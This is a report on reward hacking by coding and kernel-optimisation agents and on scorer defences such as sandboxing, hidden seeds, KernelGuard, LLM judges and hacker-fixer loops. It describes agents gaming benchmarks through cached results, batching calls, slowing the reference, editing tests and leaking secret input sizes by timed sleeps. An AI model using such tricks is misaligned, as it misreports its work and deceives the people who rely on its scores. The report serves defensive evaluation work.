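An empty kernel finishes almost at once, so its speedup can be enormous. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) adds that a kernel can also pass after writing only part of its output. A buggy kernel could pass by accident. A scorer can prevent this by running the submission before the reference, or by filling the output memory with meaningless values before the submission runs.

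Sakana AI corrected itself within days. In a statement that Halfacree reproduces, the company wrote "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers", promised a revised paper and mentioned other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Lange and colleagues added a note to the original paper saying that the memory exploit affected a small percentage of cases. The company had some warning. Halfacree reported before the correction that Sakana AI had thrown out early results because the system had reused answers from a previous PyTorch run.

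Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September 2025. With newer language models, their system reached an average speedup of 3.13 on 200 KernelBench tasks. After they removed the almost 90 tasks they considered contaminated, the average fell to 1.49. If both figures are plain averages over the tasks they cover, the removed tasks averaged a little over 5.

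Most of the tasks the filter removed had an inefficient baseline. Others allowed a kernel to pass without doing the intended work. For example, if every correct output is within 0.01 of zero and the scorer accepts errors of that size, a kernel that outputs only zeros will pass.

The revised paper gives two examples of what it calls cheating kernels, and neither interferes with the clock or the memory. One multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. PyTorch's version carried out the full multiplication, including the zeros, while the kernel only scaled each row and ran 51 times as fast. The kernel's answers are correct for any input. The February announcement reported a speedup of 57 times for the same kind of operation, so at least one of its large speedups may have been measured correctly against an inefficient baseline.

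The other example ran about 124 times as fast. Near the end, its task applies a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The list had only one number, so its share was always 1 and the kernel could skip all the computation before the softmax. This is mathematically correct too, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a faster version of the layers the task was meant to represent.

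Sakana AI's new test set, robust-kbench, checks kernels with several input sizes and starting states, and can also test gradient computation. The system reached speedups of up to 2.5x on this test set for ordinary, forward computation. Some of these kernels still slowed down on sizes that the search had not timed, as Gallego's kernels did.

### Exploits in live kernel contests

*KernelBot* describes an open platform for contests to write fast GPU code. The evaluation code is public, and the organisers release every submission after a contest. This lets entrants learn from each other, but it also lets anyone study the scorer for weaknesses.

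One contest timed 15 calls to a matrix-multiplication program and divided the total by 15. An agent's submission combined all 15 problems into a single launch and left the other 14 calls with nothing to do except return stored results. GPU MODE (2026), the community behind the contests, measured the effect on three of the four test cases:

| Case | One ordinary call | All 15 in one launch | Reported per call | Apparent speedup |
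|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.2 μs | 346.0 μs | 23.1 μs | 1.70 |
| 3 | 21.3 μs | 127.0 μs | 8.5 μs | 2.52 |
| 4 | 18.8 μs | 72.5 μs | 4.8 μs | 3.88 |

The GPU did solve all 15 problems, but the submission started the kernel once instead of 15 times, and each start takes about 19.5 microseconds however little work follows. Someone with a single problem would gain nothing. In the remaining case, the largest, combining the problems would have saved only about 8%, and the submission did not combine them.

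nataliakokoromyti, in *Fix batch-and-skip benchmark exploit via per-call timing*, proposed timing each call separately, and argued that an earlier plan to copy and shuffle the inputs was not enough. Separate times would show one very long call followed by 14 very short ones. Their average would be the same as before, however, so the scorer also has to withhold each input until its own call begins, or reject such uneven times.

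In July 2026, an entry by the user msuiche led another contest, on a standard matrix calculation called eigendecomposition, by using a stored result. It reported 1,203 microseconds, against 7,100 for second place. Twinkle, an AI agent that works for msuiche, describes the case in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*. The entrant saw the ranking and asked Twinkle how the time was possible. The submission's file name already contained the word "reuse". The entry was later removed from the ranking.

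Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, describe KernelGuard, which screens submissions on this platform. They had found exploits ranging from manipulated timers to scores that are physically impossible. KernelGuard has three layers:

- fixed rules, first written by experts, that search the code for known tricks;
- a cautious version of the hardware limit, which flags impossible times;
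- a language-model judge with tools of its own, which looks for new exploits.

When the judge flags a new trick with high confidence, KernelGuard adds a fixed rule for it, because rules take little compute to run and are easy for people to check.

Baslak and colleagues followed three contests on AMD chips for 32 days. Before they added KernelGuard, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacks. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) were, so the rate fell by about nine tenths. The study had no comparison group, and entrants may have behaved differently late in a contest for other reasons. The figures also exclude hacks that nobody recognised, so if some entrants learned to disguise their hacks, the measured rate would fall further than the true one.

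An agent could realistically disguise an exploit, because the rule-based part, *KernelGuard*, is a free program that anyone can run on a submission. The agent could keep editing the exploit until it triggers none of the rules. The judge and the hardware limit would then have to catch it.

### Measurement error without cheating

Running times vary even when no program has been made to look faster than it is. Chen, Sun and colleagues measured this variation in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (July 2026). They used three benchmarks in which agents speed up real software: GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency. Each task has a *reference patch*, the official edit that makes the program faster and serves as a standard for the agents. The researchers timed all 740 reference patches again, three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine.

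| Benchmark | Patches | Faster in all 12 replays | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 | Median change in running time | Typical standard deviation across replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% | 3.8 points |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% | 1.4 points |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% | 2.4 points |

The patches did not change between replays, so agents' tricks can't explain these failures. SWE-Perf had the steadiest times of the three, but most of its patches bring gains so small that slight variations in timing can erase them. Its median gain is also conservative, because SWE-Perf counts only the part of a gain that passes a statistical test.

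A patch that meets its benchmark's rule 95% of the time would pass all 12 replays only about 54% of the time. This strictness may explain part of the drop on GSO, where most tasks require every selected test to run at least 1.2 times as fast. It doesn't explain why 92 of SWE-Perf's 140 patches failed to beat the original program at least once.

Suppose an agent edits a program and its measured running time falls from 100 milliseconds to 97, a gain of 3%. If we take SWE-fficiency's standard deviation of 2.4 points as the error of one measured gain, this gain is only 1.25 standard deviations from zero. An agent that tested 100 useless edits once each would measure a gain at least this large for about 11 of them.

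More runs help only if their errors are independent. Suppose half of the variance comes from the type of machine, because the edit suits some processors better than others, and the other half from ordinary variation between runs. Each half then has a standard deviation of 1.7 points. With m machine types and r runs on each, the standard error is

SE = √(1.7² / m + 1.7² / (m·r)).

| Measurements | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
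|---|---|---|
| 1 run on 1 machine | 2.4 points | −1.7% to 7.7% |
| 16 runs on 1 machine | 1.8 points | −0.4% to 6.4% |
| 4 runs on each of 4 machines | 1.0 point | 1.1% to 4.9% |

Spreading the 16 runs over four machine types can show whether the edit helps on machines in general. On a single machine, 16 runs aren't enough to show this, and even a thousand would barely narrow the interval. If the official scorer uses the same machine the agent tests on, the difference between machines doesn't matter. The standard error of 16 runs is then about 0.4 points, so a 3% gain is easy to detect.

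The error for such an edit could well be larger than 2.4 points. Chen and colleagues measured that figure mostly on patches that cut the running time by half or more, and a shorter running time makes the variation a smaller share of the original time.

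## How to keep local and official scores trustworthy

Each defence covers only some of the ways a score can mislead. Anyone who relies on a score therefore needs several defences, chosen for the failures that the task makes possible:

| Failure | Defence | What it stops | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky selection | new seeds for the final comparison | gains that came from chance | quirks that all seeds share | computing time |
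| Fitting the visible cases | hidden cases of other sizes or kinds | special treatment of the visible ones | quirks that both sets share | someone has to design the cases |
| Tampering | a scorer in its own sandbox | edits to the scorer, the clock or the baseline | answers that exploit a weak check | slower runs |
| Leaked answers | no access to test data or the internet | copying | answers inferred from scores | fewer packages and documents |
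| False timing | new inputs for each timed run, limits on plausible speed | stored results, impossible speeds | false speedups of a believable size | honest programs to inspect |
| Unforeseen shortcuts | review of code and logs | tricks that no rule anticipated | well-disguised tricks | false alarms |

### Separating the scorer from the agent

A scorer is safest where the agent can't write to it. In *Relic* (2026), the evaluator copies the finished program into a one-time folder and runs it in a separate container, a sealed software environment, with no network connection. It also computes a hash of the folder before and after the run. The hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any file changes, ties the score to one exact version of the code.

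*ArchEval v0.5* (2026) describes the limits of separating agents from the official scoring system in a benchmark where they work as computer architects. The agent can't edit the official scorer, swap the workloads or read the hidden references, but it can still overfit to the scores it receives or exploit a difference between what the designers want and what the scorer measures.

Atinafu and Cohen measured how much protection slows down a run. When agents made no changes to the code, locking the scorer and blocking the test data added about 2% to the median running time. When agents edited the code freely, locking the scorer added 25% to 31%, partly because these agents triggered more rounds of scoring. Their setup controls access to files but doesn't try to stop a program from breaking out of the operating system's protections.

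Whether to allow internet access is a separate decision. NIST now runs its coding evaluations fully offline, but allows package installation and access to a list of approved sites in cybersecurity tests, where models often have legitimate reasons to look things up. In an experiment NIST cites, the company Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks, and models' scores fell by about 15%. For an optimisation agent, the owner can download the necessary packages and papers before the run begins.

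### HPCAgent-Bench as a complete grading design

HPCAgent-Bench combines most of these defences. It contains 722 tasks in which an agent must speed up a program, and a separate judge does all the grading.

The judge uses two secret seeds. While working, the agent can call a tool that runs its program on inputs from the first seed and returns only a speedup, not the program's output. The final grade uses inputs from the second seed, much as AtCoder's long contests exclude provisional cases from the system test. The inputs vary in both size and numerical values.

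Each agent runs without administrator rights in its own *namespaces*, a Linux feature that gives it a private view of files, users and running programs. It sees only its workspace, the task and read-only instructions. An automatic check confirms that the software given to agents contains neither seed.

The final grade proceeds as follows:

1. The judge checks the program's answers on a broad set of hidden inputs. One wrong answer means the task counts as unsolved.
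2. It times the program and the baseline on several inputs of different sizes. The numbers in the input change between repetitions, so a result stored from the previous call is wrong and fails the check.
3. For each input, it divides the baseline's median time by the program's and tests whether the difference could be noise.
4. The task score is the geometric mean of these speedups.

Step 3 uses the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every run of one program with every run of the other. In the published experiments, Budanaz and colleagues timed each program five times per input, which gives 25 pairs. If the new program wins at least 20 of them, the judge accepts the measured speedup, because an equally fast program would win that many only about 7.5% of the time. If it wins 19, the chance rises to 11%, above the benchmark's limit of 10%, and the judge records a speedup of exactly 1. The same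 rule applies to slowdowns.

The test reset the speedup to 1 on 215 of 8,764 correct timed inputs (2.5%). Most speedups in these experiments were large enough to stand out from noise. The test would matter more for an agent polishing a mature program, where gains are small. It is also lenient, since an equally fast program has about a 27% chance of being credited with a speedup on at least one of four inputs, although the false gain would usually be tiny.

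The judge also flags speedups above 2,000x on CPUs or 16,000x on GPUs, and run times too short for the amount of data the program has to move. Another check searches the source code for commands that sleep, read a clock, open files or load further code. Of 10,633 graded submissions, 54 went to manual inspection.

Agents tried several evasions:

- When the researchers deliberately kept the inputs fixed, one program stored its result and recognised the repeated input by its memory address and a few sampled values. It scored a speedup of 5,309. On new inputs its speedup was 20.
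- Two programs in a test of ordinary processors secretly loaded code for the GPU on the same chip and ran it there. The judge's device check flagged both.
- One agent tried to learn the secret size of the inputs. It submitted code that slept for a time calculated from that size, so that the reported speedup would reveal it. The final grade used the other seed, so the agent gained nothing, and its final program was no faster than the baseline.

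Hiding the scores as well as the inputs would prevent attempts like the last one, but it makes agents worse at the task. Without the scoring tool, agents wrote programs that were 14% slower on one set of tasks and 19% slower on another. The final grade used different inputs from the scoring tool, so this was a real loss of speed. Limiting agents to a single final submission made almost no difference to speed for the two models tested.

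While building the benchmark, Budanaz and colleagues also found that a program that ignored its input passed the correctness check on 18 tasks taken from older benchmarks. They repaired the inputs and now test every new task for this fault. A program that ignores its input still passes the stricter check in KernelBench-Verified on 14 KernelBench problems.

The experiments only tested agents built on three open-weight models, so the results don't show how well the design would work against the strongest proprietary models.

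### Detecting cheating after a run

When prevention fails, cheating has to be detected in the finished work. *EvilGenie* compared three ways to detect "reward hacking", which here means hard-coding answers or altering the tests. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI each worked on 154 hard contest problems in folders where they could edit the visible tests and the script that ran them.

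The researchers held back 30% of each problem's cases, up to ten, and flagged any program that passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. A second check flagged changes to the test files. For the third, a language model read the problem statement and the final program and judged whether the solution was legitimate. People then reviewed the flagged submissions. The published tables give these counts:

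| Detector | Submissions checked | Hacks found | Hacks missed | Other submissions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 462 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Changes to test files | 462 | 1 | 13 | 5 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 308 | 9 or 10 | 2 | 3 |

The judge's row covers only Codex and Claude Code, and the paper's tables disagree on whether those two produced 11 or 12 hacks. Four of the judge's five errors were on problems with faulty or ambiguous tests, and the fifth was a false alarm. With so few hacks, the judge's true miss rate could be from about 2% to 48%. It could be even higher, because people checked only a sample of the submissions that no detector had flagged.

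The file check found the one agent that had altered the test script. Its other five alarms were for Gemini deleting the test files after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up.

Held-out tests missed seven hacks, four because the programs passed every test and three because the programs had already failed a visible test. They flagged seven other programs, but four of those were honest attempts that were too slow or had overlooked an unusual case. The held-out cases came from the same collection as the visible ones. Three of Claude Code's programs used a shortcut that doesn't work in general, but the collection contained too few of the inputs that would have exposed it.

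Held-out tests are nevertheless the main evidence for overfitting, because overfitting concerns how well a program does on new cases. These tests should flag an honest program that fails on new cases, even though it would be a false alarm in a search for cheating. Running a thousand new seeds can usually show whether a new temperature setting in simulated annealing improves the score by half a percent, which can't be determined by reading the code.

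Judging longer work is harder. *EvilGenie* compares its results with METR's, which come from more complex tasks and show a miss rate of 17% and a false alarm rate of 4.6%. METR found cheating in 2.3% of GPT-5's runs. At those rates, a judge reading 1,000 runs would catch about 19 of 23 hacks and also flag about 45 honest runs, so most alarms would be false. This is tolerable if people check each alarm, but not if programs are rejected automatically.

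*hacktrace* (2026) argues that a monitor should learn to recognise attempted shortcuts whether or not they succeed. That matters in a long search, where an agent can repair a failed exploit and try again, as o3 did with its fake evaluator.

NIST recommends starting with a reviewer that flags too much and refining its instructions as people check what it flags. It uses several models as independent reviewers and studies the cases where they disagree. Its reviewers became more reliable when given the intended solution and examples of what counts as cheating. An annealing program has no single intended solution, so a reviewer can be given the rules and a few accepted programs instead.

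### Repairing a scorer by attacking it

A scorer's owner can also look for weaknesses before the agent finds them. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automate this with three roles. A hacker tries to get a high score without solving the task, a fixer changes the scorer to block the exploit, and a solver checks that honest solutions still pass. The hacker then attacks the repaired scorer.

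The hacker can read the scorer's source code, which helps it find less obvious weaknesses. For example, KernelBench measures speedup relative to a reference program, so slowing the reference raises the result. In one task the hacker found the reference in memory and made it do useless calculations before every timed run, which led to a reported speedup of 93,862x. An agent without the source code did not find this trick in 49 attempts.

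A relatively weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, made the repairs. Zhong and colleagues then used the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro to attack the scorers and to solve the tasks honestly. Besides KernelBench, they used 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests agents on work in a command line:

| | Before repairs | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: attacks using published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench: attacks without hints | 76% | 0% |
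| KernelBench: honest solutions accepted | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench: attacks using published exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench: attacks without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench: honest solutions accepted | 76% | 65% |

The 98% for honest KernelBench solutions required an extra step. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with one fixed reference solution. This solution never called the standard PyTorch function for loading custom GPU code, so the check did not detect that some repairs blocked that function. As a result, the finished scorer rejected every honest kernel. The researchers showed the fixer these failures and had it relax the scorer, which restored the 98% without allowing any of the tested attacks to succeed again.

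The 0% figures also need careful interpretation. For KernelBench, the researchers collected the attacks once and replayed them against each version of the scorer. The result shows that the repairs stopped those attacks, but an attacker who studied the repaired scorer might find others.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested this in October. They first moved each scorer into its own sandbox, which received only the files that the agent was supposed to produce, and then ran a similar loop. Claude Opus 5 attacked the scorers at each stage:

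| Benchmark and attacker's knowledge | Original scorer | Separate sandbox | Sandbox and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench: no hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Terminal Bench: published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Terminal Bench: scorer's source code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| KernelBench: no hints | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| KernelBench: published exploits | 67.9% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
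| KernelBench: scorer's source code | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |

The repairs barely reduced the success rate of honest attempts. Opus 5 succeeded in 93.1% of its attempts on the original Terminal Bench tasks and 91.2% after the repairs, and its success rate on KernelBench went from 98.7% to 98.1%. The loop tested every repair on stored honest solutions and on a fresh attempt. Without these tests and a review of each repair, the Terminal Bench success rate fell to 71.2%.

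On KernelBench, the separate sandbox alone stopped nearly all attacks by an agent that couldn't read the scorer's source code. It did little against an agent that could, and even the repaired scorer failed most of the time against that agent. Keeping the source code secret therefore helps a great deal, but this isn't always possible. In an AtCoder contest, for instance, the visualizer contains much of the scoring code.

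All these attackers had instructions to cheat, so the percentages measure how easily agents can exploit a scorer, not how often they try. Some weaknesses cannot be fixed. For example, one Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

### Rules the agent can follow

Clear rules are easy to add, but their effect varies by model. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and gave some prompts an added rule about valid solutions. With the rule, the share of runs with reward hacking, meaning an illegitimate gain on the benchmark, fell from 62% to 38% for GPT-5.4. For Claude Opus, it fell from 79% to 73%, a change within the margin of error.

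NIST advises evaluators to state all the rules they intend to enforce and no others. In a test where models exploit a known software flaw, one of its own prompts had forbidden looking up any further information, even though NIST considered it reasonable to download the program's source code, as human researchers do. The new rule permits that but forbids looking up detailed analyses or ready-made exploits. Clearer rules like this also reduced false alarms from NIST's automatic reviewers.

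NIST judges whether a score is valid by what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the model understood. An owner can therefore reject a program that exploits the scorer without determining whether the agent meant to cheat.

### A protocol for a run of several days

The following procedure draws on the defences above and is meant for an agent working for three days on a problem like AHC006, using a machine that can run 13 cases at once. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

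1. **State what the program may rely on.** It may use everything in the problem statement, including how the cases are drawn, and constants tuned on many seeds. It may not store routes for particular seeds or depend on a quirk of the local generator. For a speed task, the rules should also name the machine and the input sizes. In HPCAgent-Bench, 29% of the C programs that the researchers moved to a second machine used instructions specific to the first machine's processor family.
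2. **Check the generator against the statement.** Generate a few hundred cases and compare their ranges, minimum distances and averages with the statement and any official examples. If the organisers supply no generator, have two agents write one independently and investigate any differences.
3. **Test the scorer with bad programs.** Try one that ignores its input, one that delivers 49 orders and one that runs too long. Then ask a separate agent to get a high score without solving the problem. After each repair, run several different honest programs again.
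4. **Separate the official copy of the scorer.** Run it under another user account or in a container, with read-only files and no network. It should accept only source code and compile the program itself. The agent can still write its own test tools, but only this scorer decides which version becomes the new best.
5. **Divide the seeds.** Give the agent full results on a few hundred working seeds. Reserve a second set for choosing between the best versions, and return only whether a version clearly wins. Draw the final seeds at random after the agent has stopped, so that it has nothing to find.
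6. **Keep every version and review sudden jumps.** Hold back an unusually large gain until someone has examined it.
7. **Confirm the final program on the fresh seeds.** Run the starting program and the previous best on the same seeds for comparison.

Whether a gain counts as a sudden jump depends on the run. If the last 20 accepted changes gained about 0.2% each, a gain of 5% is worth checking. It may be a real discovery. The reviewer can rerun the version with new seeds on an otherwise idle machine and read the code changes.

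The problem statement may also give a limit that no honest program can pass. In AHC006, every restaurant is at least 100 units from its destination, so a route that visits both and returns to the office is at least 200 long. No case can therefore score more than

10⁸ / (1000 + 200) = 83,333.

This limit is very loose, since a route of length 5,000 scores 16,667, but it is easy to check. If the jump turns out to be an exploit, the owner should reject the code and also remove it from the agent's history, because Vaid's agents often copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected.

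Reviewing only large jumps in score misses exploits that raise it slightly. A language model should therefore also read each new best-scoring version, and a person should read a random sample of the agent's logs.

The final confirmation is cheap. All three programs can finish 1,000 cases each in under eight minutes. Their average scores don't show how safe the final program is from the time limit, though, and one failure makes the whole AHC006 total zero. If a program finishes all 1,000 cases in time, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% per case, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 100 official cases is

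1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ = 26%.

It is safer to look at the slowest running times and leave a margin. Stopping the search at 1.85 seconds instead of 1.98 shortens it by about 7%.

If the final program does worse than expected, the owner can return to an earlier version, but then has to confirm that version on newly drawn seeds. The owner should also avoid judging the agent by a single run. When Budanaz and colleagues ran the same agent 20 times on one text-search task, with the same settings, its final programs ranged from half to nearly 100 times the baseline's speed.
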